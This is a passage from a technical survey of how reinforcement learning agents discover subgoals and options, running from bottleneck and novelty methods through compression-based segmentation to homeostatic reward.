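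These two-room tests still relied partly on success, because the researchers used the goal as the target of the cut and the agent had to know where it was. *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning* (Şimşek and Barto, 2004) describes a method that doesn't use the goal at all. The agent looks for states after which it enters places it has not visited recently, so it needs no reward and can find subgoals before it has ever reached the goal. It picked the doorway in 25 of 30 repeats on the two-room grid, though the researchers had tuned the method on that grid. In a maze of six rooms, it produced about 15 subgoals per repeat, of which 30% were doorways and another 24% were one step from a doorway.

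In large worlds, the time needed to analyse the whole map grows steeply with the number of states, and a single cut through it can miss bottlenecks that matter locally. For example, if a shortcut joins two distant squares in an otherwise open grid, any balanced cut must also run through many ordinary squares. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, draw a small map from only the most recent moves, 500 in their experiments, and look for a cut that the agent rarely crosses. Because a short sample can contain false bottlenecks, they accept a state only if it lies on such a cut in a large enough share of the maps that include it. In each of 50 repeats on the two-room grid, the agent found exactly one subgoal, which was the doorway in 34 repeats and a square next to it in the other 16.

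The same method works when the bottleneck isn't a place. In a task where a taxi must collect and deliver a passenger, 93% of the subgoals were states in which the taxi had just reached the passenger or picked them up. Picking up the passenger opens up a new part of the state space, much as a doorway does.

In *Dynamic Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning via Clustering* (2004), Mannor, Menache and colleagues group the states of the map into regions and learn options for moving between them. Each option's goal is a whole region rather than a single state, which better fits the idea of a goal as a set of states.

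Ignoring whether runs succeeded makes these methods faster and their subgoals useful for more tasks. Şimşek and colleagues point out that being able to reach a doorway is useful whatever the agent has to do in the next room. But the map doesn't show what the agent needs, so a doorway to a large empty room looks as good as one to a room with a charger. An agent with a low battery would still have to compare its successes and failures to learn which doorway to use.

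### Where the approach stood in 2025

In their overview, Klissarov and colleagues give a version of the diverse density formula that measures how much of a run the agent spent in a state, so it favours states where the agent lingers. The original formula avoids this because its factor for a successful run is already 1 after a single visit. They also describe a method that Stolle and Precup proposed in 2002, which doesn't need failed runs. The agent solves many tasks in the same world and uses the states that keep appearing in the solutions as subgoals.

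Klissarov and colleagues see two main problems with bottleneck methods in general. Most need an explicit map of separate states, so they struggle in large or continuous worlds. With a few exceptions, researchers also have not established how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent collect more reward or plan faster.

One recent method divides up each run and groups the pieces. Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*, train a neural network to spot change points, the moments at which the pattern of states, actions and rewards shifts. Nobody labels these moments by hand. The network learns from rough labels that the system generates itself wherever the agent's predictions suddenly go wrong or the reward changes abruptly. The method then works as follows:

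1. Cut each run at its change points.
2. Summarise each segment as a list of numbers.
3. Group similar segments, and make the typical member of each group a subgoal.
4. Train one option per group to imitate the actions in its segments, then improve it by reinforcement learning with a bonus for reaching the subgoal.

The researchers added this to Option-Critic, a method that learns several options at once from reward alone. They tested it in a grid with four rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 runs. With four options, the new agent needed 36% fewer steps per run on average than plain Option-Critic, and it did about 65% better in the 200 runs after the move. In a continuous task, steering a ball through a maze, its best reward was about 12% higher.

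These figures don't show that the subgoals were good. The researchers report how fast the agents learned, but not which states the groups picked out, so we can't tell whether the agent found the doorways. Part of the gain could also have come from using the change points to decide when to stop each option, or from a training term that kept the options different from one another. McGovern and Barto's replay experiments separated the value of a subgoal from the value of the practice that came with it, but Arumugam and colleagues report no equivalent test. They acknowledge that their automatic labels may be unreliable in very random worlds, and that the network needs fairly long runs to detect changes accurately.

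## Learning which features define a subgoal: option discovery up to Montezuma's Revenge

In a grid world, a doorway is a single square, so an agent that finds the square has found the whole subgoal. A camera image of a doorway also shows the lighting, the furniture and whatever else is in view, which makes the subgoal harder to identify. McGovern and Barto avoided this problem with their simulated robot by deciding in advance that only the ball mattered. Without such help, an agent has to learn which features of a state make it worth reaching again.

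### Skill chaining and Option-Critic

In *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (2009), Konidaris and Barto built subgoals backwards from the end of the task. The agent first learns an option that reaches the final goal, and uses its successes and failures to learn which states the option works from. Those states become the goal of the next option, and the chain grows until it covers the agent's starting state. In Pinball, a simulated task of steering a ball around obstacles, this worked better than learning one policy for the whole task. The agent doesn't need to look for bottleneck states, but it must reach the final goal by some other means before it can start the chain. Klissarov and colleagues also point out that each option drives all the state variables into a certain range, which may be unnecessary or even impossible.

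Option-Critic, the method that Arumugam and colleagues extended, adjusts each option's policy and stopping rule directly to increase the task reward, without stated goals. In a world with four rooms, the resulting options helped the agent adapt when the goal moved. However, Klissarov and colleagues report that the options often collapse: either each one lasts a single step, or the agent uses the same option all the time. This happens because the update for the stopping rule depends on *Q*(*s*, *o*) − *V*(*s*), the value of carrying on with option *o* minus the value of choosing afresh. If the agent always picks the best option, choosing afresh is never worse than carrying on, so this difference is never positive and the update never favours carrying on. A common remedy is to penalise the agent slightly for switching, but someone has to tune the penalty for each environment.

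### Why a whole state makes a poor subgoal

Most option discovery uses subgoals, but Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, argue that it usually represents them badly. The agent picks an interesting state and learns to recreate every aspect of it, which they call state-reaching. They contrast this with a person learning to ride a bicycle, who, after balancing for the first time, tries to repeat the speed and the balance but not the weather or the colour of their T-shirt.

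Suppose a robot has picked up a cup from a table that holds five other objects, each of which can be in any of ten places. The robot could be holding the cup in any of 100,000 arrangements of the other objects, but a subgoal defined as the whole state matches only one of them. The robot will rarely reach that state, so it gets very few successes to learn from. If someone moves one of the other objects, the robot can grip the cup correctly and still fail. It would need a new option for every arrangement, although the skill is the same each time.

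Many researchers have chosen the relevant variables themselves, such as the agent's position in a navigation task, which Bagaria and colleagues say sidesteps the problem of learning them. Methods that learn whether two states are similar need less help from a designer, but most still use every feature.

### Finding the relevant features from many examples

An agent with many examples of a subgoal can see which features stay the same and which vary. Niekum and Barto used this idea in *Clustering via Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Portable Skill Discovery* (2011). Their simulated agent had to activate three beacons in the right order. Each beacon gave off a red, green or blue light, and the colours and positions changed from task to task. Six sensors measured the agent's north–south and east–west distance from each colour.

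Whenever the agent activated a beacon for the first time in a run, it saved its sensor readings. After collecting 10,000 sets of readings, it grouped them with a clustering algorithm that also set the number of groups. The algorithm found three groups in all ten repeats of the experiment, one for each colour. In the green group, for example, the agent was always close to the green light, while its distances from the other lights varied widely. The option for this group therefore stopped near the green light, wherever the others were.

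Agents with these options solved new tasks much faster than agents with only single moves. But options learned from a single task would not have transferred. The lights stay put within a task, so an agent near the green light is always at roughly the same distance from the other two. The agent can only learn that those distances aren't part of the subgoal from tasks that put the lights in different places.

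The number of groups also affected performance. When the researchers forced a similar algorithm to form only two groups, the agent did worse than one with no options, because an option learned from a group that mixes two colours may lead to either light. Agents with five or six groups still did better than the agent without options.

The researchers supplied the signal that marked each activation and sensors that already separated the colours. An agent with a need could instead use a rise in its battery level as the signal, and the groups would show which features its successes shared. But it would need many successes, and an agent that has just opened a door for the first time has only one.

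### From a jump in novelty to a subgoal

Bagaria and colleagues designed their method for an agent with a single example. A neural network estimates the novelty of each image as roughly 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the agent has seen similar images. Novelty is therefore about 0.71 on the second occasion and 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent creates a subgoal as follows:

1. After a stretch of exploration, find the most novel image. Continue only if its novelty is more than one standard deviation above the running average.
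2. Choose one or more dull images from the same run for comparison.
3. Divide the novel image into candidate features, such as the player, a key and a door.
4. Work out how much each feature contributes to the difference in novelty, and keep those that contribute enough.
5. Store these parts of the image. Any later image that matches them closely enough counts as reaching the subgoal.

The stored parts and the matching rule form a classifier, which sorts images by whether they satisfy the subgoal. The agent doesn't have to make the rest of the image match.

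In simple grid worlds, the agent carries out step 4 by replacing one feature at a time with its counterpart from a dull image. It keeps the feature if the replacement lowers novelty by more than 0.1. In the invented example below, a player has just picked up a key for the first time, and the image's novelty is 0.80.

| Feature | Novel image | Dull image | Novelty after replacement | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
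| Key | Carried | On the floor | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Player's position | Corridor | Side room | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Door | Closed | Closed | 0.80 | 0 |

Only the feature for the key exceeds the threshold, so the subgoal is to be carrying the key, regardless of the player's position or the door's state.

This test fails when either of two features alone would make the image novel. When a player enters a new room, for example, both the walls and the enemies may be new. Putting back the old walls hardly reduces novelty because the enemies are still new, and putting back the old enemies hardly reduces it either, so the agent would discard both features.

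For more complex images, the researchers therefore use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it raises novelty when the new features are added to the dull image in every possible order. For example, novelty might be 0.8 if the walls, the enemies or both are new, and 0.2 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first then raises novelty by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3. Trying every order would take far too long for a real image, so the agent uses an approximation called DeepSHAP, which works backwards through the novelty network to give each pixel a share of the increase. The agent averages these shares over each feature and keeps the features that are more than one standard deviation above the mean.

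### Training and reusing the option

The agent uses the classifier as the goal set and builds an option from it in the usual way. A single neural network learns the policies for all the options. One of its inputs is the stored parts of the image for the current subgoal, with everything else blanked out.

Successes are rare at first, so the agent also learns from subgoals it reached by accident. After each run, it picks five of these and stores the relevant parts of the run as if it had been aiming for them. This technique is called hindsight experience replay.

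The start set comes from the option's value, which estimates the chance of reaching the subgoal, discounted for time. In the simpler environments, the agent can start an option only where this value exceeds 0.1. Such a cut-off can hinder a policy that is still improving. As Klissarov and colleagues explain, a failure lowers the estimate, so the agent tries the option less often from that state and gets less of the practice it needs. In the most complex environment, Bagaria and colleagues use no cut-off, and a low value only makes the agent less likely to choose the option.

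The agent prefers options that have earned task reward or that lead to promising places to explore. It follows the chosen option to its subgoal and explores from there. If it finds another jump in novelty, it creates another subgoal.

### Results in three games

Bagaria and colleagues tested the method in three environments where the agent sees images and receives very few rewards. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to search several rooms for a key and unlock a door. In VisualTaxi, it collects a passenger on a 10 by 10 grid and delivers them to one of eight destinations. Both give a reward only when the whole task is complete. The third environment is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that has long been a standard test of exploration, in which the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps, keys and enemies.

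They compared their agent with three others:

- R2D2 learns without options and explores by taking occasional random actions.
- CFN also has no options, but receives a bonus for novelty.
- Pixel Equality discovers subgoals and trains options in the same way as the new agent, but its classifier compares the whole image.

Over five repeats, the new agent had the best final score in all three environments. Pixel Equality beat CFN in KeyCorridor but did worse in the other two. Adding options to a novelty-seeking agent therefore didn't reliably help when each subgoal was a whole image.

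This comparison is confounded because the agent explores for new subgoals only after reaching an old one, so an agent with hard-to-reach subgoals also discovers fewer of them. To remove this effect, the researchers ran a separate control in Montezuma's Revenge. An exploring agent first collected a fixed set of novel images, then each method built classifiers from this set and learned to reach the resulting subgoals. Over four repeats, the agent that compared whole images scored 0, while the one that used selected features finished with about 1,100 points.

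This is good evidence that whole-image subgoals are hard to learn, but the control differs from the feature-based classifier in both what it compares and how strictly it compares it. Pixel Equality accepts an image only if the squared differences over all its pixels add up to less than 0.01, so the match must be almost exact. The feature-based classifier is far more lenient. In Montezuma's Revenge, it accepts a match if the boxes around the stored and current features overlap by more than 30% of their combined area. Some of the gain may therefore come from the looser test rather than from the choice of features. Loosening the whole-image test would probably not be enough, because a key covers so few pixels that the test might accept images in which it is missing. The researchers do not report trying this.

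They also checked what the classifiers had learned. When the player first entered a new room, the agent picked out parts of the image that identified the room and left out the score and the number of lives. In KeyCorridor, one subgoal was to enter the locked room containing the ball, regardless of where the key was or whether the door was open. In Montezuma's Revenge, the median classifier responded to about 71 states. One of the broadest responded whenever the player was in a certain part of the screen, in any room. This subgoal is reusable, but the same spot on the screen may be a ladder in one room and a trap in another, so a classifier that responds to many states isn't necessarily useful.

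### Novelty is not a need

A jump in novelty, rather than a need, leads to each new subgoal, though the game's score influences where the agent explores and which options it uses. As a result, some subgoals are useless. Bagaria and colleagues found some that depended on moving enemies, which the player can't control.

Another classifier responded when the player picked up a key with exactly one life left. The number of lives doesn't affect what the key can open, so it is a by-product, but the combination was new to the agent. The agent builds each classifier from one example and cannot correct it later. If it grouped many key pickups together, as Niekum and Barto did with the beacons, it could detect that the number of lives varied.

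Novelty also fades with experience. A charger stops being novel after a few visits, but the robot goes on needing it.

The method for selecting features might still be useful to an agent with needs, though Bagaria and colleagues have not tried this. One could train a network to predict when the battery level will start to rise, and then work out which features of the image account for the prediction. If the robot compared its image from the charging plate with uneventful images from elsewhere in room A, it could rule out "being in room A" after a single success, because the room is the same in all of them. It couldn't rule out a feature that appeared at the same moment as the plate, such as the view of a particular wall.

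### When discovery pays for itself

In a revised version of their overview, Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering options can take more time and computation than solving the problem without them. They argue that the main question is whether the later benefits make up for the resources spent on discovery, and how long that takes.

For example, suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps to discover options, which then reduce the steps it needs to learn each new task from 10,000 to 8,000. It must learn 50 tasks to recover the steps used in discovery. If it has only one task to learn, it would do better without options. McGovern and Barto's experiments are consistent with this, since their doorway option helped little beyond ordinary practice until the goal moved.

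The kind of task matters as well as the number of tasks. Klissarov and colleagues expect options to help most when tasks are long and share parts that the agent can reuse. A very hard task may have no such parts. Existing data or a pretrained model can also make options easier to discover. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, Bagaria and colleagues use a pretrained model to divide the images into objects. They show that their agent can reuse options in different parts of a game, but they don't test whether those options speed up learning in a new game.

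A larger collection of options gives the agent more choices to consider at each decision, and Niekum and Barto warn that learning may eventually slow down as the collection grows. In Montezuma's Revenge, the number of options rose quickly at first and began to level off at around 200. The researchers had added a filter that usually blocks a new subgoal if an existing classifier has responded within a few steps of the novel image. This filter works only if the classifiers are fairly general, because a classifier that accepts only one exact image will hardly ever respond again.

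Options can also rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from working out each movement, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. An agent that can still choose individual actions could find the right movements, but would take longer to learn.

### The cost of seeing an option through

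Even a good option can waste time if the agent has to finish it. Suppose an agent is heading for one doorway when it slips and ends up beside another that is just as useful. If it has to finish its option, it will walk back to the first doorway.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide this loss into two parts. One comes from finishing every option when the agent could reconsider at each step. The other comes from training, because an agent that expects to finish every option learns to choose differently from one that expects to be able to switch. They built a small grid world in which the average number of steps to the goal shows both effects:

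| | Finishes each option | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish each option | 12 | 11 |
| Trained to reconsider at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the agent reconsider saves only one step if its training stays the same. Training it to reconsider saves another three. But an agent trained this way takes 14 steps if it has to finish its options, which is more than it would take without the training.

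The same pattern appeared with Option-Critic in a four-room world. In one test, the agent had eight options, and a third of its moves sent it to a random neighbouring square. It needed 28.9 steps on average when it followed each option to its end and 23.4 when it reconsidered its choice of option at every step. An agent whose training accounted for this reconsidering needed 16.8.

Committing to an option is still useful during training. Agents that reconsidered at every step from the beginning learned less well, probably because they rarely followed one course long enough to reach new places. Liu and Jing therefore have the agent finish its options while it gathers experience, but calculate the values as if it could switch at any time. After training, the agent reconsiders at every step. The option's goal still determines what the agent learns to do, but the agent can switch before reaching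 that goal.

Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering an option before it finishes never makes the result worse if there are only two levels, options and single actions, and the agent already chooses options as well as possible for an agent that always finishes them. With more levels, reconsidering can do harm unless the levels fit together in a particular way, because a lower level may be learning from a different reward than the level above it. Bagaria and colleagues' agent has two levels and follows each option until it succeeds or runs out of time, so it may score lower than it would if it reconsidered.

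## Grouping the action sequences themselves

The methods described so far look for subgoals among the states an agent visits. Another family of methods cuts each recorded run of behaviour into segments, groups related segments and treats each group as a skill. If the cuts fall where one purpose ends and the next begins, the end of each segment is a candidate subgoal. Researchers usually apply these methods to recorded demonstrations by another agent, with no rewards or labels for what that agent was trying to do. A run of just 20 actions can be cut in more than half a million ways, so a method needs a criterion for choosing one.

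### Naming a repeated chunk

Data compression gives one reason to prefer one set of skills over another. If a set captures the real structure of the behaviour, we can describe the runs briefly by listing each skill once and then writing every run as a sequence of skill names. Under the minimum description length principle, we choose the set that gives the list and the rewritten runs the smallest combined length.

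Suppose a robot can roll forward (F) or back (B), turn left (L) or right (R), and close its gripper (G). It has made three runs:

- F F L G R F F L G
- B F F L G
- F F L G F F L G R

Written out in full, these runs contain 23 symbols. The chunk F F L G occurs five times. If we call it X, the runs become X R X, B X and X X R, for a total of 8 symbols. The dictionary entry takes 5 more, one for the name and four for the moves.

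| What gets a name | Symbols in the runs | Symbols in the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| F F | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| F F L G | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Each whole run | 3 | 26 | 29 |

Naming each whole run makes the rewritten runs as short as possible, but the dictionary then has to contain all the original moves. Naming F F L G gives the shortest combined length of runs and dictionary because the sequence is both long and frequent.

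Actual methods count bits, because every new name makes all the names slightly more expensive. Picking one of five symbols takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, while picking one of six takes 2.58. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, use this formula for the total:

Σ (|*p*| log₂ *K* + log₂ *L*) + *n* log₂ *M*

The sum runs over the chunks *p* in the dictionary, which always includes the single moves. Here |*p*| is the length of chunk *p*, *K* is the number of different moves, *L* is the longest length allowed, *M* is the number of dictionary entries and *n* is the number of chunks needed to write out the runs. When *L* is 4, naming F F L G reduces the total for the three runs from 75 bits to 54. Naming F F saves only about a quarter of a bit.

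### Learning options via compression

The robot's chunk is a fixed list of moves, so it would fail if the object were one square further away. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to skills that can react to their surroundings.

One approach builds on an existing type of model that reproduces demonstrations using hidden skills. At each step, the model either continues the current skill or starts a new one, then chooses an action that depends on both the skill and the state. Earlier researchers trained such models to maximise likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the recorded actions. But likelihood alone doesn't determine where one skill should end and the next begin. A model can reproduce the demonstrations perfectly with one skill for each whole run or one for each single action, but neither division helps much with a new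 task.

Jiang and colleagues therefore looked for the model with the shortest code among those that reproduce the demonstrations well enough. They define the code length as

(average number of skills per run) × *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the share of segments that use skill *z*. *H* is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to name a skill if frequent skills get short names. In the example above, the three runs average 7.7 single moves at 1.98 bits each, or 15.2 bits per run. With the chunk X, they average 2.7 skills at 1.30 bits each, or 3.5 bits per run.

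But by this measure, giving each whole run its own name would score even better, at 1.6 bits per run, because the formula counts the rewritten runs and leaves out the dictionary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. Their model also has a fixed number of skills, which makes it hard to give each of thousands of runs its own. In practice, they had more trouble with skills that were too short. Training tended to get stuck on skills that lasted a single step, so they made every skill last at least three steps during training.

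The researchers tested the method in a 10 by 10 grid where an agent has to collect objects in a given order. A search algorithm produced 2,000 demonstrations with three objects each. The model received the grid and the moves, but not the list of objects to collect. They then compared the model's cuts with the moments when the agent picked up an object. Precision is the share of the model's cuts that were correct, and recall is the share of pick-ups that it found. DDO and VTA are two earlier methods that only maximise likelihood.

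| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| DDO, skills of at least three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| VTA, skills of at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The first two methods found all or nearly all of the pick-ups only because they cut the sequences after almost every action. With the compression objective, each skill consisted of going to an object and picking it up.

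The agent could then use these skills alongside its single actions to learn new tasks. When it had to collect five objects and received a reward only at the end, it was the only agent to earn high rewards. The agents with DDO or VTA skills earned nothing.

On tasks with three objects, however, the longer DDO skills worked about as well, even though they ended at seemingly random places. They usually moved the agent towards some object, which was enough to help it explore. A skill can therefore speed up learning without matching any subgoal, so faster learning is weak evidence that a method has divided the action sequences in the right places.

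### Finding subgoals inside a trained model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) look for the segments inside a neural network that has already learned to imitate the demonstrations. The network is a sequence model that predicts an agent's next action from what the agent has observed so far, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it.

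The demonstrations come from two simulated worlds. In one, an agent moves around a 7 by 7 grid and has to step on coloured squares in a certain order. In the other, the agent does the same task on a smaller grid by controlling the forces at the eight joints of a four-legged robot called the ant. The layout changes from run to run, and the recordings don't include the order of colours.

Predicting the agent's next move is easier with information about where it is heading. The researchers tested whether the model had learned to represent this by training simple classifiers to read the current subgoal from its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In the grid world, which has four subgoals, the classifiers were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the model onwards. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the first few steps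 towards two different colours may be the same.

They then tried to change where the agent was heading. A controller is a matrix *U* that alters the activations *e* in the middle of the model:

*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

The researchers used subgoal labels to train one controller for each subgoal. By switching the controllers on in the right order, they got the model to complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than any in its training data. The model had therefore learned how to reach each subgoal, and only needed to be steered towards the right one.

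### How the switching points arise

The next step was to do this without labels. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the sequence model, so that it could no longer change, and added a second network called the metacontroller. At each step *t*, the metacontroller proposes a code *z̃*ₜ, a short list of numbers that it can turn into a controller. A gate βₜ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to use:

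*z*ₜ = βₜ*z̃*ₜ + (1 − βₜ)*z*ₜ₋₁

A gate of 0 keeps the old code, so the agent continues heading for the same place, while a gate of 1 replaces it with the new code. Values in between give a weighted average of the two. If a number is 2 in the old code and 10 in the new one, a gate of 0.1 gives 2.8.

During training, the metacontroller sees the whole run, including the future. It could therefore simply pass on the correct action at every step. To prevent this, training minimises the sum of two costs over all steps:

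−ln *p*(*a*ₜ) + α*D*ₜ

The first term is high when the steered model gives a low probability to the recorded action *a*ₜ. The second measures how far the distribution of proposals is from a standard bell curve that is the same for every run. *D*ₜ is 0 when the proposal contains no information about the run, and α sets the size of the penalty for that information.

None of these loss terms involves subgoals or directly penalises switching. But while the gate is closed, the proposed codes have no effect, so they can be uninformative and add nothing to the loss. The metacontroller only needs to incur a penalty when it opens the gate to let in a new code. Since the frozen model can already reach a subgoal, one informative code per subgoal is enough. The loss is therefore lowest when the gate opens as the agent changes its subgoal and stays closed in between.

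After training, the gate was indeed nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it opened when the subgoal changed. The evidence is less systematic than the precision and recall measured by Jiang and colleagues. The researchers show three example runs from each world and, for a separate analysis, judged by eye whether the switching matched the subgoals.

Freezing the sequence model was essential. When the researchers trained it together with the metacontroller, the gate usually opened only once, at the start. The model then had a single code for the whole run, as in the robot example, where each dictionary entry was a whole run.

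The researchers also tested whether a code stands for a destination or a pattern of movement. They collected codes that were active when the ant reached a certain colour, then switched them on partway through runs in new layouts. This increased the share of runs that reached the intended colour from 23% to 36%. In another test, the ant had to go straight from colour 0 to colour 1, which it had not done in any demonstration. The codes increased its success rate from 10% to 24%. The same joint movements would lead to different places in different layouts, so the codes must contain something about the destination. But most attempts still failed. The researchers point out that they obtained the codes by noisy random sampling.

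### Learning from a single reward

Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes as actions for reinforcement learning. A new policy chooses a code, the frozen model carries it out, and the policy chooses again when the gate opens. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence of colours and 0 otherwise.

The test sequence in the grid world has six subgoals, twice as many as any demonstration. An agent that chose among the four possible subgoals at random would get all six right once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts. By contrast, sampling single actions from the pretrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts.

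The agent that chose codes reached a high success rate in both worlds. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million runs:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning of single actions hardly ever received a reward to learn from.
- An agent whose gate was always open began with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve. It had to make a new choice at every step, so it was hard to tell which choices had earned the reward.
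- The version that trained both networks together stayed close to zero.
- CompILE, a 2019 method that segments demonstrations by likelihood, also stayed close to zero, even though the researchers gave it a maximum number of segments and an expected switching rate.

These comparisons support both the gate and the frozen model, since removing either one prevented learning. However, the rewards had some influence on the segments, because the researchers tried several values of α and kept the one that performed best on the test task. They chose the other methods' settings the same way. Someone without a test task would need another way to choose α. Kobayashi and colleagues also caution that their worlds are simple and controlled, and they leave larger models to future work.

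### Goals already present in the data

In the grid world, each subgoal is a pair of colours. The researchers built all 16 training tasks from the same four pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. The demonstrators therefore always went to colour 1 straight after colour 0. The layouts are random, so the structure that the metacontroller recovered came from the researchers' task list, not from the world itself. If they had paired 0 with 5, the gate would presumably have learned to open after 5.

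The same objection applies to the work of Jiang and colleagues, because their demonstrations came from a search algorithm that was collecting objects one by one. Such demonstrations are a reasonable way to test whether a method can infer hidden goals, but an agent still looking for its first goal doesn't have them.

If a robot makes 1,000 random moves, choosing each time from the same four, any particular chunk of four moves will occur about four times by chance. By Xu and colleagues' formula, describing the moves takes about 2,016 bits without the chunk and 2,320 bits with it, because every symbol takes more bits once the chunk has its own name, and the chunk is too rare to make up for this. Random wandering therefore contains no skills to extract, even if it led the robot to a charger several times.

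Segmentation also works less well when behaviour is partly random. Kobayashi and colleagues' sequence model could still learn about subgoals from demonstrations that included some random moves. But their metacontroller found the subgoals more reliably from cleaner data, so they trained it on demonstrations that were closer to optimal. Jiang and colleagues also describe noisy data as an open challenge. Segmentation is therefore better suited to an agent that already succeeds fairly often and needs to work out which parts of its behaviour to keep.

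### When frequent chunks get in the way

Compressing only successful runs could reduce the problem. Xu and colleagues do this while training small language models on text-based tasks. They start with a hand-written list of basic skills, such as exploring and taking an object. Their program then joins neighbouring skills that often occur together, and keeps each new chunk if it shortens the total description. The agent loses a little reward for each chunk needed to describe a successful run, so it learns to succeed in ways that reuse common chunks.

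In a set of household tasks, this increased success in unfamiliar scenes from 80% to 93%. But a simple penalty on the number of steps achieved 92%, so most of the gain came from shorter runs rather than reuse. The two penalties differed more in cooking tasks, where the agent succeeded 75% of the time with ordinary training, 64% with the penalty on steps and 82% with the penalty on chunks. The agent with the penalty on steps often burned food by cooking ingredients that were already cooked.

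The cooking tasks also show that the most frequent chunks may not be the most useful. Xu and colleagues normally build the dictionary from a store of past successes as well as the latest ones. Most of these successes came from easy recipes, so chunks from those recipes crowded out the mixtures of cutting and cooking that hard recipes required. Without the store, the agent solved 18.5% of the hard recipes instead of 9%, and it still solved nearly all the easy ones.

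Compressing only successful runs doesn't remove by-products either. If a robot always backs away from a wall before it sets off, that sequence of actions gets a name too.

### One goal, several movements

The opposite error is to split a single skill because its movements vary. The simplest methods cut wherever consecutive actions differ sharply. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) describes one such method for recordings of computer use. The method represents each action by 15 numbers, including its type and screen position, and cuts where the distance between neighbouring actions exceeds a threshold. By this measure, a click on a text box and the typing that follows are at least as far apart as two clicks in opposite corners of the screen. The paper acknowledges that the method can therefore cut in the middle of a skill.

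A method can avoid some of these errors by comparing what the agent sees instead of what it does. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) segments recordings of Minecraft and a simpler game, Craftax, without using the actions. The method gives every frame one of a fixed number of skill labels. It favours labels whose typical frames look similar to the one being labelled, and penalises changes of label within a short time. It usually gave the same label to collecting wood from different directions.

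To check the segments, the researchers wrote a program that labelled the true skills from events in the game, such as a new item in the player's inventory, and measured how much the segments overlapped with these labels. The two older methods, OMPN and CompILE, also received the actions and the true order of the skills.

| Task | Harvey and colleagues | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: collect wood and stone | 63% | 75% | 76% |
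| Craftax: make a stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 30% | 45% |
| Minecraft: 14 types of skill | 38% | 14% | 6% |
| Minecraft: 44 types of skill | 31% | 14% | 6% |

The new method did much better on the harder tasks with less information, but its segments in Minecraft were still far from the true ones. Part of the difficulty is that walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone, and only the surrounding frames show which goal the agent is pursuing.

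Harvey and colleagues then looked for larger routines by compressing the sequences of labels. They used Sequitur, an algorithm that creates a new name whenever the same two neighbouring symbols occur twice. On the wood and stone task, it found nine different structures across 500 runs, the same number as with the true labels. In Minecraft with 14 types of skill, it found a different structure for each of the 500 runs, compared with 151 structures for the true labels. Sequitur needs exact matches, so a single wrong label can make it miss a repeated routine.

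Imperfect segments can still be useful. The researchers turned them into options by imitating the actions in each segment and training classifiers to recognise where it may start and stop. This step required recorded actions. In Craftax, an agent with these options and the larger routines learned to make a wooden pickaxe almost perfectly within about 30,000 steps, while an agent with only single actions failed. In Minecraft, the agent collected a log about half the time, while an agent whose options came from the true labels did so every time.

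The classifier that identifies where a segment stops is the closest these methods come to a goal the agent can recognise. However, it only tests whether a routine is finished, not whether the routine meets a need.

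## Agents trained directly on internal needs

None of the agents in the experiments so far had a bodily need such as hunger. Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives an agent such needs and rewards it for satisfying them. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near their ideal levels. The designer chooses the agent's variables and their ideal levels.

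### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the agent's internal state *H* as a point in a space with one dimension for each internal variable. The ideal point in this space is the set point. The drive measures how far away it is:

*D*(*H*) = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

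Here *h*₁ is the current level of the first variable and *h*₁\* is its ideal level. The numbers *n* and *m* control the shape of the drive, and if both are 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. When an event moves the internal state from *H* to *H*′, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H*′)

Suppose an agent must regulate its energy and temperature, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. It eats food that raises its energy by one unit and leaves its temperature unchanged.

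| Energy below set point | Temperature below set point | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
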